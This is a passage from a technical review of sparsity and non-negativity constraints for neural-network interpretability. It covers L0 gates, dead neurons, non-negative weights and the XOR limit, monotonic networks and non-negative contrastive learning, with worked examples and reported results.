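Suppose log α is 0. If u is 0.1, then s is about 0.04, 1.2s − 0.1 is negative, and the gate is exactly 0. If u is 0.5, the gate is 0.5, and if u is 0.9, it is exactly 1. Without the stretching, the gate could approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. The probability that it is open is

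$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\log \alpha - \beta \log \tfrac{0.1}{1.1}\right)$$

which comes to 83% here. This probability changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can lower it. The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all gates. After training, the randomness disappears and z is computed from 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1, limited to the same range. That makes the gate exactly zero once log α is below about −2.4.

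Whether a gate closes depends on how much its weight helps the predictions. Suppose that removing a weight w raises the loss by w². The increases for the four weights are then 0.81, 0.16, 0.0025 and 0.09. With λ = 0.05, only the third increase is smaller than λ, so training removes only the third weight, as in the table. With λ = 0.1, it also removes the fourth.

Louizos and colleagues wanted smaller, faster networks, and their experiments used one gate per neuron or image filter instead of one per weight. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), a paper on modelling materials, uses the same gates partly for readability, on the grounds that many active parameters make a learned material law harder to interpret. It draws the gates at random on the first pass and computes them without randomness after that.

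### Gradients through a step

Random gates are one way to train through a function with no useful slope. Another is to compute the output with the exact function and the gradients with a different slope. Take an on-off switch that returns 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so it gives gradient descent no information about whether to move the threshold. A straight-through gradient treats the switch as if it passed changes in its input through unaltered. A surrogate gradient uses the slope of a similar smooth function. Gao and colleagues use the sigmoid's slope when they search for circuits, because every neuron in the search has an on-off mask. Louizos and colleagues object that straight-through gradients are biased, meaning that even their average can differ from the true gradient.

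Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues show how to choose the substitute slope so that it estimates the average effect of a tiny change to a JumpReLU threshold. Such a change usually has no effect on a single input, but across many inputs it does, because a few lie close enough to the threshold to switch on or off. The method estimates the average effect from the inputs that fall inside a narrow window around the threshold.

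For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 inputs fall in a window from 0.4 to 0.6 around a threshold of 0.5. If they are spread evenly, there is one input for every 0.01, so raising the threshold by 0.01 silences the neuron on about one input in 1,000. Training weighs the reduction in the L0 penalty against the increase in reconstruction error on such inputs. A narrow window gives a noisy estimate because it contains few inputs, while a wide one biases the estimate by including inputs too far from the threshold to be relevant. The paper uses a width of 0.001 for data scaled to a mean square of 1.

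### Why constraints usually tighten gradually

At the start of training the weights are random, so their sizes are a poor guide to which connections the network will need. Imposing the final limit immediately would select weights almost arbitrarily, and under top-k that choice is hard to reverse. Gao and colleagues start with no limit, then steadily reduce the number of nonzero weights allowed over the first half of training. For their largest, sparsest models, they found it better to spread the reduction over 80% of training. They also raise the learning rate as weights are removed, in proportion to one over the square root of the fraction remaining. If one weight in 1,000 remains, this multiplies the rate by about 32. Without this adjustment, they found no benefit from tightening the limit gradually.

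The exact schedule may matter less than one would expect. A bug made the biases and the tables that connect words to the network go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training. Gao and colleagues left the bug in because fixing it made the models very slightly worse.

Penalties can also start low. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) raises an L1 penalty from 0.001 to 0.1 over 50 passes through the data. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) uses a penalty that becomes weaker for neurons that are often active and stronger for the rest. The penalty starts out equal for all neurons, because otherwise a neuron that happened to be inactive at first would get the maximum penalty and never recover. Networks with binary weights may tighten their constraint in stages for similar reasons.

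### When the network evades a penalty

Training can lower an L1 penalty on activations without making the network easier to read. Suppose a neuron outputs 2 and the next layer multiplies this by 3. If training divides the neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and multiplies its outgoing weight by ten, the neuron outputs 0.2, the next layer multiplies this by 30, and the result is still 6. The neuron's contribution to the penalty has dropped by 90%, but the same neurons are active. When this happens across a layer, the penalty keeps falling while the number of active neurons stays the same and the next layer's weights grow.

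*Saturating Auto-Encoders* suggests fixing the length of each neuron's outgoing weights at 1, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues do the same in their sparse autoencoders. Another option is to multiply each activation by the length of its outgoing weights before adding it to the penalty. In the example, the penalty would then be 6 both before the change (2 × 3) and after it (0.2 × 30). Whittington and colleagues, who penalise squared activations, also penalise the weights, because arbitrarily large weights could otherwise make up for reduced activity. Top-k and L0 do not have this weakness, since scaling a whole layer changes neither the order of its activations nor the number of non-zero ones.

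### Dead neurons

If a ReLU neuron's sum is negative on every input, its output and gradient are always zero. The loss can't revive this dead neuron unless changes in earlier layers alter its inputs. With top-k, a neuron must also rank among the k largest on at least one input to avoid being dead. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an extreme case in which all inputs share one large component. That component largely determines each neuron's sum, so the same k neurons are selected every time. With 8,192 neurons and k = 64, 99.2% would be dead. Subtracting the average input before the layer would remove the shared component.

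Dead neurons waste capacity and make a wide layer look larger than it is. They are common with every kind of activation constraint. Wang and colleagues put a ReLU on the outputs of an image network and found that 86 of 512 neurons were inactive on all images. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), more than 30% were inactive at the recommended L1 penalty, and stronger penalties left more inactive. These shares are not directly comparable, because the second study counts a neuron as dead if it is inactive for one training step of about a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Some neurons counted as dead still fire occasionally, as many did in *SynthSAEBench* (2026).

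Findings also conflict on whether L1 or top-k produces more dead neurons. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* reports 41.7% dead neurons with L1 and 34.4% with top-k on one set of artificial images. But its L1 networks were much sparser, with over 99% of activations at zero against 90%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that hard selection, as in top-k, makes the problem worse. On artificial data with strongly overlapping features, over 95% of neurons died with top-k and about 41% with their adaptive penalty. They trained the top-k version without the usual remedies for dead neurons, so the gap is probably smaller in practice.

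The most direct remedy for dead neurons is to reinitialize them periodically. Every 1,000 steps, Korznikov and colleagues give new random weights to any neuron that is active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. At the end of training, 3.5% of neurons were dead in the network they chose to study, but 22.9% were dead in their widest and sparsest network. The method is therefore limited when a network has many neurons but only a few can be active at once.

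In an autoencoder, a dead neuron's new weights can be based on the reconstruction error instead of chosen at random, so that the neuron starts with something useful to represent. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws a random input for each dead neuron and calculates the autoencoder's error in reconstructing it. It points the neuron's outgoing weights in the direction of that error, sets the incoming weights to the same direction scaled by 0.1, and resets the bias to zero.

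Autoencoders can also use an auxiliary loss, which trains dead neurons to reconstruct the error left by the other neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that up to 90% of neurons were dead without any remedy. With this loss, and with incoming weights that start as a copy of the outgoing ones, only 7% were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million neurons. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), the loss reduced the average number of dead neurons from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. It works less well at extreme sparsity, where *SynthSAEBench* still found many dead neurons.

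Wang and colleagues instead change the gradient. Their layer outputs ReLU(z) but uses the slope of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, during training:

$$\text{output} = [\mathrm{ReLU}(z)] + \mathrm{GELU}(z) - [\mathrm{GELU}(z)]$$

Terms in square brackets are treated as constants when computing the gradient. The two GELU terms cancel in the output, but the one outside the brackets still contributes a gradient. At z = −0.4, the neuron outputs zero but receives about 20% of the normal gradient, so it can become active again. This made the neurons more diverse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs, but did worse than plain ReLU on the larger images of ImageNet-100. This may be because GELU's slope turns slightly negative below about z = −0.75, which would push a deeply inactive neuron the wrong way.

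Weight sparsity can kill a neuron by removing its connections. To guard against this, Gao and colleagues have top-k keep at least four non-zero weights per neuron. A neuron with only the four weights in the worked example would therefore keep all of them. They doubt the rule is worthwhile, because it raises the loss and has no clear effect on readability. They also suspect that it keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which could make a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic.

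## Non-negative weights

Forbidding negative weights is the simplest constraint to state, and it addresses one reason networks are hard to read, which is that contributions can cancel. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 0.9, and the next neuron gives them weights of 5 and −5. Their contributions of 4.5 and −4.5 add up to 0, so two weights that each look important have no effect together. Nobody can tell what the first weight does without knowing the second one and how often the two neurons are active together. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, some combination of the other weights may offset any given weight. *Towards Better Understanding of Data* (Zurada, 2014) names such cancellation as one reason why networks with hidden layers are hard to understand.

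If neither weights nor activations can be negative, every contribution is zero or more. So if one input contributes 4.5, the neuron's sum before the bias is at least 4.5, whatever the other inputs are. The bias can still be negative, in which case it acts as a threshold. With weights of 1 on two on-off inputs, a ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 is active when either input is on, and one with a bias of −1.5 is active only when both are.

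The same reasoning works across layers. A neuron usually affects the output along several paths, and the weights along a path multiply. If one path has weights 2 and 3 and another has 2 and −3, their effects of 6 and −6 cancel whenever both paths are active. *MonoNet* derives the general rule that, with non-negative weights, raising one neuron cannot lower any neuron in a later layer. This is because the rate at which a neuron responds to one in the previous layer is the weight times the slope of the nonlinearity, and that slope is never negative for the usual nonlinearities.

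*Deep in the Bowel* uses non-negative weights, enforced by projection, in a network that predicts the levels of gut chemicals from the abundance of microbes. More of a microbe can therefore only raise a prediction. The network also became sparser. However, it has no direct way to represent a microbe that consumes one of the chemicals.

### Digits and news stories

In *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, Chorowski and Zurada (2015) trained classifiers with non-negative weights on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Reuters news stories sorted by topic. They compared the learned patterns with those of an ordinary network, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorization. The constrained network found the parts of digits mentioned earlier. According to Hosseini-Asl and colleagues, it also found meaningful features in the text,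 but its random starting weights made the method hard to use with several layers.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues therefore trained one layer at a time as an autoencoder. They stacked the trained layers, added a softmax layer, which turns a score for each class into probabilities, and then fine-tuned the network on labelled examples. As described earlier, their penalty left some negative weights behind. Ayinde and Zurada (2018), in *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data*, tried to remove more of them. Their loss has three parts: the reconstruction error, a term that keeps each hidden neuron's average activation near 0.05, and a penalty on each weight w that, like the earlier one, applies only if w is negative:

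$$f(w) = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 |w| + \dfrac{\alpha_2}{2}\, w^2 & \text{if } w < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } w \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

Here α₁ is 0.0003 and α₂ is 0.003. The squared (L2) part is the earlier penalty, and like any squared penalty it leaves many small weights. Its pull towards zero is 0.003 times the size of the weight, so if the rest of the loss pushes a weight downwards with a constant force of 0.0001, the weight settles at −0.033. The L1 part adds a pull of 0.0003, which is stronger than the push, so the weight would return to zero.

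In the actual experiments, Ayinde and Zurada replaced the absolute value with a smooth curve for weights between −0.1 and 0, because its kink at zero can cause numerical trouble. On that stretch the L1 pull is 0.0003 × |w|/0.1, or 0.003 times the size of the weight, which is exactly the L2 pull. For small negative weights, the new penalty is therefore twice the old one, the same as if α₂ had been doubled, and the weight in the example settles at −0.017 instead of zero. The paper accordingly reports that most weights, rather than all, became non-negative.

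Ayinde and Zurada trained a tiny network of this kind on the digits 1, 2 and 6 to show how someone might read one. It had 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 10 neurons and 3 outputs. They followed one image of a 2 through it. In the first hidden layer, the fourth and seventh neurons were the most active, at 0.12 and 0.13, and their weights formed pictures of parts of the digit. These two had strong connections to four neurons in the second hidden layer, which had activations between 0.06 and 0.09. Those four had the strongest connections to the output for "2", to which the network gave a probability of 99.62%.

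A similar network for photographs of toys from the NORB dataset gave a more useful demonstration because it made mistakes. It misclassified two pictures of four-legged animals as airplanes, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.60. The activations suggested that this happened because no hidden neuron had learned a feature typical of the animals.

### Accuracy and readability of the autoencoders

For the accuracy tests, Ayinde and Zurada used larger networks, with about 200 neurons in the first hidden layer and 20 in the second. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, before and after fine-tuning.

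| Training of the hidden layers | MNIST before | MNIST after | NORB before | NORB after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 73.5% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.4% |
| L2 penalty on negative weights | 84.4% | 97.4% | 69.6% | 81.7% |
| L1 and L2 penalty on negative weights | 84.7% | 97.4% | 69.5% | 81.2% |
| Older autoencoder with strictly non-negative weights | 70.2% | 97.0% | 20.8% | 73.8% |

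The penalties helped a lot before fine-tuning but made almost no difference afterwards. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found a small advantage for the L2 penalty on MNIST, 97.9% against 97.3%, with nearly the same network. Since the two papers disagree about the direction of the effect on accuracy, it is probably close to zero at this scale. The autoencoder in the last row has lower accuracy, but it differs in other ways too, so the strict constraint may not be the cause. In *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits*, the unconstrained network was slightly more accurate and learned slightly faster, while the constrained one had fewer active hidden neurons.

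Fine-tuning can also undo part of the constraint. When Hosseini-Asl and colleagues fine-tuned their network, they penalised negative weights only in the softmax layer, and 5.76% of the weights in the first layer became negative. The accuracy after fine-tuning was therefore measured on a network in which some cancellation is possible again.

For Reuters, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.15% with the L2 penalty and 78.60% without it. They also list the 20 words with the largest weights for the seven hidden neurons, out of 15, that matched a topic most clearly. The list for grain is easy to read and begins with "grain", "wheat", "crop" and "corn". The list for company acquisitions has "bank" and "merger" but also "barrel" and "barley". The other eight neurons are presumably harder to name.

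Ayinde and Zurada don't report accuracy on Reuters, but they trace the connections in a network with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. Its outputs for company earnings and acquisitions both depended mainly on the same two neurons in the second layer, which responded to the same three lists of words. The lists show roughly what the two topics have in common, but a reader has to look at weaker connections to see how the network tells them apart.

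The evidence that the constraint made the networks sparser is mostly visual. Pictures and histograms of the MNIST and NORB weights show fewer negative values and smaller, more local patterns. For activations, the paper measures how far each neuron's average is from 0.05. This is a weak test, because a neuron that outputs 0.05 on every image would get a perfect score even though it is always active and carries no information.

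There is even less evidence that non-negative weights make a network readable. Neither paper measured whether people could understand the neurons, although a word intrusion test would have suited the Reuters lists. Ayinde and Zurada ran their comparison of MNIST patterns only once, so it is unclear how much the pictures depend on the starting weights. They also kept the digit network small because they expected a larger one to be harder to interpret. Penalising negative weights probably tends to produce more local patterns in small networks, but these experiments cannot show that it makes large networks readable.

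### Why XOR becomes impossible

Requiring non-negative weights prevents cancellation, but it also restricts what a network can compute. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that a network with non-negative weights and non-decreasing activation functions can only compute non-decreasing functions. If some inputs rise and none fall, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall, so no activation can fall either. The same argument applies to each later layer, including the output. Biases don't affect it because they stay fixed when the inputs change.

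Their example is a deer that has to tell edible leaves from toxic ones. Red straight leaves and green curved leaves are edible, while green straight leaves and red curved leaves are toxic. If x₁ is 1 for red and x₂ is 1 for curved, the correct output is 1 (edible) when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR ("exclusive or"). The network has to output 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). But moving from (1, 0) to (1, 1) only raises an input, so the output cannot fall. At least one of the two outputs must therefore be wrong by 0.5 or more, however many neurons or layers the network has. A network that always outputs 0.5 does just as well by this measure, since it is never wrong by more than 0.5.

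Many ordinary tasks have the same problem. For example, an output that is high only for normal body temperatures has to rise and then fall as temperature increases. Wang, Powell and colleagues show that the limit also applies to convolutional networks, and that a single negative weight can be enough to solve XOR. With h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the output h₁ − 2h₂ is correct for all four leaves.

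### Getting the lost functions back

One way to solve XOR without a negative weight is to supply each input x together with 1 − x. The network then has separate inputs for red, green, curved and straight, and two hidden neurons are enough:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(x_1 + (1 - x_2) - 1\big), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((1 - x_1) + x_2 - 1\big), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

| Leaf | x₁, x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
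|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, straight | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, straight | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green, curved | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, curved | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is easy to read, since h₁ means "red and straight" and h₂ means "green and curved". It is still consistent with the theorem, because the output never falls when one of the four inputs rises alone. But a leaf cannot become more red without becoming less green, so no leaf is at least as high as a different leaf on all four inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't restrict how the network can classify leaves. Engineers use a similar trick, called a dual-rail representation, in analog circuits. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) cites a proof that this representation lets circuits of monotone elements, combined with controlled voltage sources, approximate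 any function.

The extra inputs allow a mild form of cancellation. If a neuron gives a weight of 5 to both "red" and "green", the two contributions add up to 5 whatever the colour. This is easy to correct because the two inputs are a pair. For instance, weights of 7 and 5 have the same effect as weights of 2 and 0 with a bias that is 5 higher.

A softmax layer also gets around this limit, which explains how the digit classifiers could work at all. Ayinde and Zurada mention a result by Chorowski and Zurada that networks with non-negative weights can divide any set of points into classes in every possible way, provided that the biases are suitable. This is compatible with the XOR proof, because the proof assumes that the last nonlinearity acts on each output separately, whereas softmax compares the outputs. For example, using h₁ and h₂ from the network with the negative weight, the score for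 "edible" can be h₁ and the score for "toxic" can be 2h₂ + 0.5. None of the weights in these scores is negative, and the higher score gives the right class for every leaf. A red curved leaf scores 2 for edible and 2.5 for toxic.

Even with non-negative weights, cancellation can return in the last step, the softmax. A neuron with a large weight to the "edible" score may still lower the probability of "edible" if it raises the "toxic" score more. Readers therefore have to compare a neuron's weights across all the classes.

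*Hidden Monotonicity* shows how general this is. Any ReLU network can be rewritten as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights, without changing its output. The key step is the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b$$

which replaces a subtraction inside the network with one that can wait until the end. Since this works even for a network that nobody can read, non-negative weights in two networks whose outputs are subtracted do not guarantee readability. In deep networks the numbers in both halves also tend to become extremely large, because nothing cancels along the way.

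Training such a pair from the start may be more useful. The same paper did this on MNIST and gave the second network the inverted image, 1 − x. The first network then responded mainly to strokes that were present and the second to strokes that were missing. The evidence for this difference is again mostly pictures.

*MonoNet* keeps the constraint but applies it only to the layers after one chosen layer. The earlier layers may use negative weights, so they can solve XOR. A reader knows which direction each neuron in the chosen layer moves the output, but still has to find out by other means what that neuron responds to.

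### Monotonic networks

For some problems, the user wants an output that never falls as an input rises. A predicted risk of default, for instance, should not fall because an applicant has missed more payments. Networks that guarantee this are called monotonic. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) traces the use of non-negative weights for this purpose to Archer and Wang in 1993. The alternative is to penalize the network whenever the output falls as the input rises, but Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that training usually applies this penalty only at the data points, so the network may not be monotonic elsewhere.

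A further drawback of non-negative weights is that a ReLU network with them can only compute convex functions, whose slope never decreases as an input rises. It cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off, such as 0, 1 and 1 at doses of 0, 1 and 2, because a convex function that is 0 at the first dose and 1 at the last can be at most 0.5 at the middle one. Older monotonic networks therefore used nonlinearities that are bounded on both sides, such as the sigmoid, but these have nearly flat regions in which training is slow.

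Sartor and colleagues show that alternating ReLU with its mirror image, min(x, 0), which rises to zero and then stays flat, is enough. The dose example needs only 1 + min(x − 1, 0). They also prove that four layers can match any finite set of data points that obeys the monotonic rule. The proof sorts the points by their target values, say 2, 5 and 6. The first three layers build a neuron for each point that is on for that point and for all points with higher targets. The output layer starts at 2, adds 3 if the second neuron is on and adds 1 if the third is on. These steps are never negative because the targets are in order. The construction needs at least one neuron per data point and very large weights, so the proof does not show what such a network will learn in training.

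The same paper proves that a four-layer ReLU network with only zero or negative weights can approximate any monotonic function, although one with only non-negative weights cannot. Every path that contributes to the output passes through four negative weights, whose product is positive. Paths therefore cannot cancel each other, just as in a network with non-negative weights. Preventing cancellation requires only that all paths have the same sign, so individual weights can be negative.

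Sartor and colleagues tested a related design on five tabular datasets. The simpler network in the comparison below has non-negative weights and sigmoid activations.

| Dataset and measure | Inputs that must be monotonic | Non-negative weights with sigmoid | Sartor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending), accuracy | 4 of 13 | 69.3% | 69.5% |
| Loan default, accuracy | 5 of 28 | 65.2% | 65.4% |
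| Heart disease, accuracy | 2 of 13 | 89% | 94% |
| Car fuel economy, mean squared error | 3 of 7 | 10.31 | 7.34 |
| Blog feedback, root mean squared error | 8 of 280 | 0.154 | 0.149 |

The new design matched or beat every other monotonic method in the study. Its lead over the simpler network is clear for heart disease and probably real for cars, but very small for the two largest classification problems. The comparison includes no unconstrained neural network, so it does not show how much the monotonic rule reduces accuracy. In most of these datasets, the rule also covers only a minority of the inputs, and readers cannot infer from it in which direction the other inputs move the prediction.

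The layer that produced these results is easy to misread, because its weights may have either sign:

$$\text{output} = W^{+}\sigma(x) + W^{-}\sigma(-x) + b$$

W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ the negative ones, and σ is the nonlinearity. With ReLU and a weight of −2, inputs of −3, −1 and 1 contribute −6, −2 and 0. The contribution rises with the input even though the weight is negative. The sign only determines whether the contribution levels off for positive or negative inputs.

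*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a different structure for the same class of functions. Its network has several branches. Most of them take the largest of several weighted sums with non-negative weights and pass it through a small monotonic network. The output is the smallest branch result, which allows the function to level off, as min(x, 1) does. The paper proves that this design can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes. The design is meant for certifying safety, but it could also make the network easier to read, because a single branch determines the output on any one input unless there is a tie.

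## Non-negative activations

A network with non-negative activations can still subtract, because its weights can be negative, so it can compute XOR. ReLU already enforces the constraint in most hidden layers, but the layer that produces a network's final features often has no ReLU. Without it, some training losses do nothing to make individual neurons meaningful.

### Rotation symmetry

The clearest case is contrastive learning, which trains image networks without labels. The training program makes two altered copies of each photograph, such as two different crops. The loss falls when the two copies produce similar lists of activations and rises when different photographs do. The loss measures similarity with the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

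Rotating all the lists by the same angle leaves every inner product unchanged. Suppose two photographs have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. After a rotation by 45° the features are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and the inner products are still 1 and 0. The loss is therefore the same, but the second neuron is now equally active on both photographs. For any rotation matrix R,

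$$(Rf(x))^{T}(Rf(x')) = f(x)^{T}R^{T}R\,f(x') = f(x)^{T}f(x')$$

because RᵀR is the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues point out that this applies to every loss that depends only on inner products or distances between pairs of inputs, which covers most contrastive losses. If one optimal network has readable neurons, infinitely many equally good ones do not.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) argues that even when individual neurons are mixed, a network can keep two functions in separate sets of directions that don't line up with its neurons. The test is to remove each set in turn and check that this impairs only one function. This requires finding the directions first, and a constraint that tied them to neurons would make that search unnecessary.

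Non-negativity can do this, as the two photographs show. Their features form the 2-by-2 identity matrix, and a rotation by an angle θ turns it into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix contains both sin θ and −sin θ, so one of them is negative unless θ is 0° or 180°. At 180° the cosines are −1, which leaves only 0°. Reflections also preserve inner products, but the only one without a negative entry swaps the two axes. This switches the two neurons, and each still responds to a single photograph.

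The argument works because these features lie on the axes. If they were (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), a rotation of up to 38° in either direction would keep every entry positive. Non-negativity therefore fixes the neurons only if some inputs activate one neuron and leave the others at or near zero.

### Non-negative contrastive learning

Wang and colleagues apply ReLU to the final features of a contrastive network and change nothing else. In the version they analyse, the loss is

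$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{T}f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)^{T}f(x^{-}))^2\big], \qquad f(x) \ge 0$$

where 𝔼 is an average, x and x⁺ are copies of the same photograph, and x⁻ is a copy of a photograph drawn separately at random. The first term rewards similarity and the second penalises overlap. Without the constraint, overlap can cancel: (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an inner product of 0 although both neurons are active on both photographs. Non-negative entries cannot cancel, so the inner product is zero only if no neuron is active on both. This is why the constraint also makes activations sparse.

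The loss is a matrix factorization in disguise. Let P(x, x′) be the probability that training draws x and x′ as a matching pair, and P(x) the probability of x alone. Define a table A with entries P(x, x′)/√(P(x)P(x′)), and a table F whose row for x is √P(x) times the features f(x). Then

$$\lVert A - FF^{T}\rVert^2 = \sum A_{xx'}^2 \;-\; 2\sum P(x,x')\,f(x)^{T}f(x') \;+\; \sum P(x)P(x')\,(f(x)^{T}f(x'))^2$$

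The first sum does not depend on the network, and the other two are the terms of the loss. Minimising the loss therefore approximates a table of probabilities by the product of a non-negative table with itself. This is closely related to the factorization that extracted lips and noses from photographs of faces.

Wang and colleagues use this link to prove when the features are unique. They suppose that the photographs fall into hidden classes, which may be finer than the labels, such as breeds of dog. The layer has as many neurons as there are classes. The proof needs two assumptions:

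- The two copies in a matching pair are independent draws from the same hidden class.
- Every hidden class contains at least one image that belongs to no other class.

Up to the order of the neurons, the best features are then

$$\phi_c(x) = \frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

so each neuron reports how probable one class c is. With two equally common classes, an image that belongs to the first with a probability of 80% has the features (1.13, 0.28). The images that belong to a single class lie on the axes, like the two photographs above, and they rule out every rotation.

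The first assumption is hard to accept for ordinary classes, because two crops of the same photograph have much more in common than photographs of two random dogs. Wang and colleagues reply that the classes can be as narrow as necessary, even one per photograph. But the theorem needs one neuron per class, so at that extreme the layer would need a neuron for every training photograph, and each neuron would represent only its own photograph. The theorem is useful if some classes are narrow enough to satisfy the assumption but broad enough to interest a reader.

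### What the constraint did on photographs

Wang and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes, with and without the constraint. In the table, SEPIN values are multiplied by 100, and linear probing values show the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the finished features.

| | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| SEPIN@1 | 0.88 | 7.43 |
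| SEPIN@10 | 0.79 | 5.93 |
| SEPIN@100 | 0.69 | 3.87 |
| SEPIN@all | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Linear probing | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 77.3% | 79.2% |

About 90% of the features in the constrained networks were zero on any one image, compared with almost none in the ordinary networks. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. However, the probing figures in the table come from an earlier layer, because contrastive networks usually do better there. On the non-negative layer, probing accuracy was 68.9%, compared with 66.8% for the same layer of the ordinary network.

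Wang and colleagues attribute the tiny difference in SEPIN@all to noisy neurons among the 2,048. This is a reason to rank the neurons before interpreting any, and average activation is a good way to rank them. Probing accuracy stayed at 68.9% with only the 512 most active neurons, but fell to 64.3% with 512 random ones. In the ordinary network the choice hardly mattered (66.5% against 66.2%), which is what we would expect if rotation had spread the information evenly.

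The constraint also works with other losses. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier with labels and applied ReLU to its final features and the weights of its last layer. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 76.1% to 78.6%, but the gain was less than one point when the network had an extra layer before the output. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026) applies ReLU to the features of other label-free methods, including VICReg.

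### Features that several classes share

Cui, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning*, object that the loss works against features that different classes share. For example, if a bird photograph contains blue sky, two copies of it both do, so the first term of the loss raises the activation of a neuron for blue sky. A bird photograph and an aeroplane photograph may also both contain blue sky, and for that pair the second term lowers the activation. Cui and colleagues argue that the two effects roughly cancel on average but vary a lot from batch to batch, so the neuron never acquires a clear meaning.

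Their measurements on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Neurons that were active more often had more variable gradients, with rank correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 during training. Neurons with more variable gradients had lower class consistency, with correlations of about −0.5 to −0.7. But a neuron that is active on most images cannot favour one class out of a hundred, regardless of its gradients, so frequent activity may explain both correlations.

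Their remedy is to put a gate on each neuron. A small additional network calculates an opening probability for every gate from the image. If the probability is above 0.5, the activation passes unchanged, and otherwise it becomes zero. Training uses straight-through gradients and a penalty of strength λ that draws the probabilities towards a low value ρ. According to their analysis, a gate closes if

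$$\gamma\,\pi(1-\pi) < \lambda \log(1/\rho)$$

where π is the share of images that have the feature and γ depends on the settings of the contrastive loss. A sky that appears in 95% of images gives π(1 − π) = 0.0475, against 0.25 for a feature of half the images, so the gate for the sky closes first. But a feature of only 5% of images also gives 0.0475, and the purpose was to keep rare, distinctive features. The formula is thus an incomplete explanation of the method.

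With the gates, average class consistency on ImageNet-100 rose from 14.9% to 36.1% and linear probing accuracy from 69.6% to 70.4%, while training took 13% longer. In a deeper network, consistency rose from 6.4% to 13.4%. Keeping only the k largest activations, without gates, gave a consistency of 14.3% on ImageNet-100, so limiting activity alone did not have the same effect. Gates that could be partly open gave much lower consistency than gates that were either open or closed on CIFAR-100 (8.5% against 22.0%), but only slightly lower on ImageNet-100 (33.2% against 36.1%).

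These numbers probably overstate how much easier the neurons became to read. A neuron that clearly detects sky gets as low a class consistency score as one that detects wheels, so closing its gate can raise the average even if the other neurons don't change. Information about backgrounds did survive. A linear classifier recognised the background of bird photographs 93.4% of the time with gates and 93.3% without them. But Cui and colleagues resolve the conflict over shared features by suppressing those features, so the method suits readers who care about what distinguishes the classes.

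### Why low energy separates factors

Contrastive features relate to classes, but many properties of an image, such as the size of an object or its brightness, vary continuously. Whittington and colleagues prove that non-negativity can give such factors their own neurons too, provided that training keeps the activations small. They measure the size of the activations by their energy, the average sum of the squared activations.

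Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are each uniform between −a and a, and a neuron outputs 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ plus a bias. Because the factors are independent, e₁ is sometimes near −a while e₂ is near a, which brings the weighted sum close to −1.4a. The bias must therefore be at least 1.4a to keep the output from going negative. A neuron that outputs e₁ plus a bias needs a bias of only a.

| | Mixed neurons | Separate neurons |
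|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + 1.4a | e₁ + a |
| Second neuron | 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ + 1.4a | e₂ + a |
| Variance of each neuron | 0.33a² | 0.33a² |
| Squared bias of each neuron | 1.96a² | a² |
| Total energy | 4.59a² | 2.67a² |

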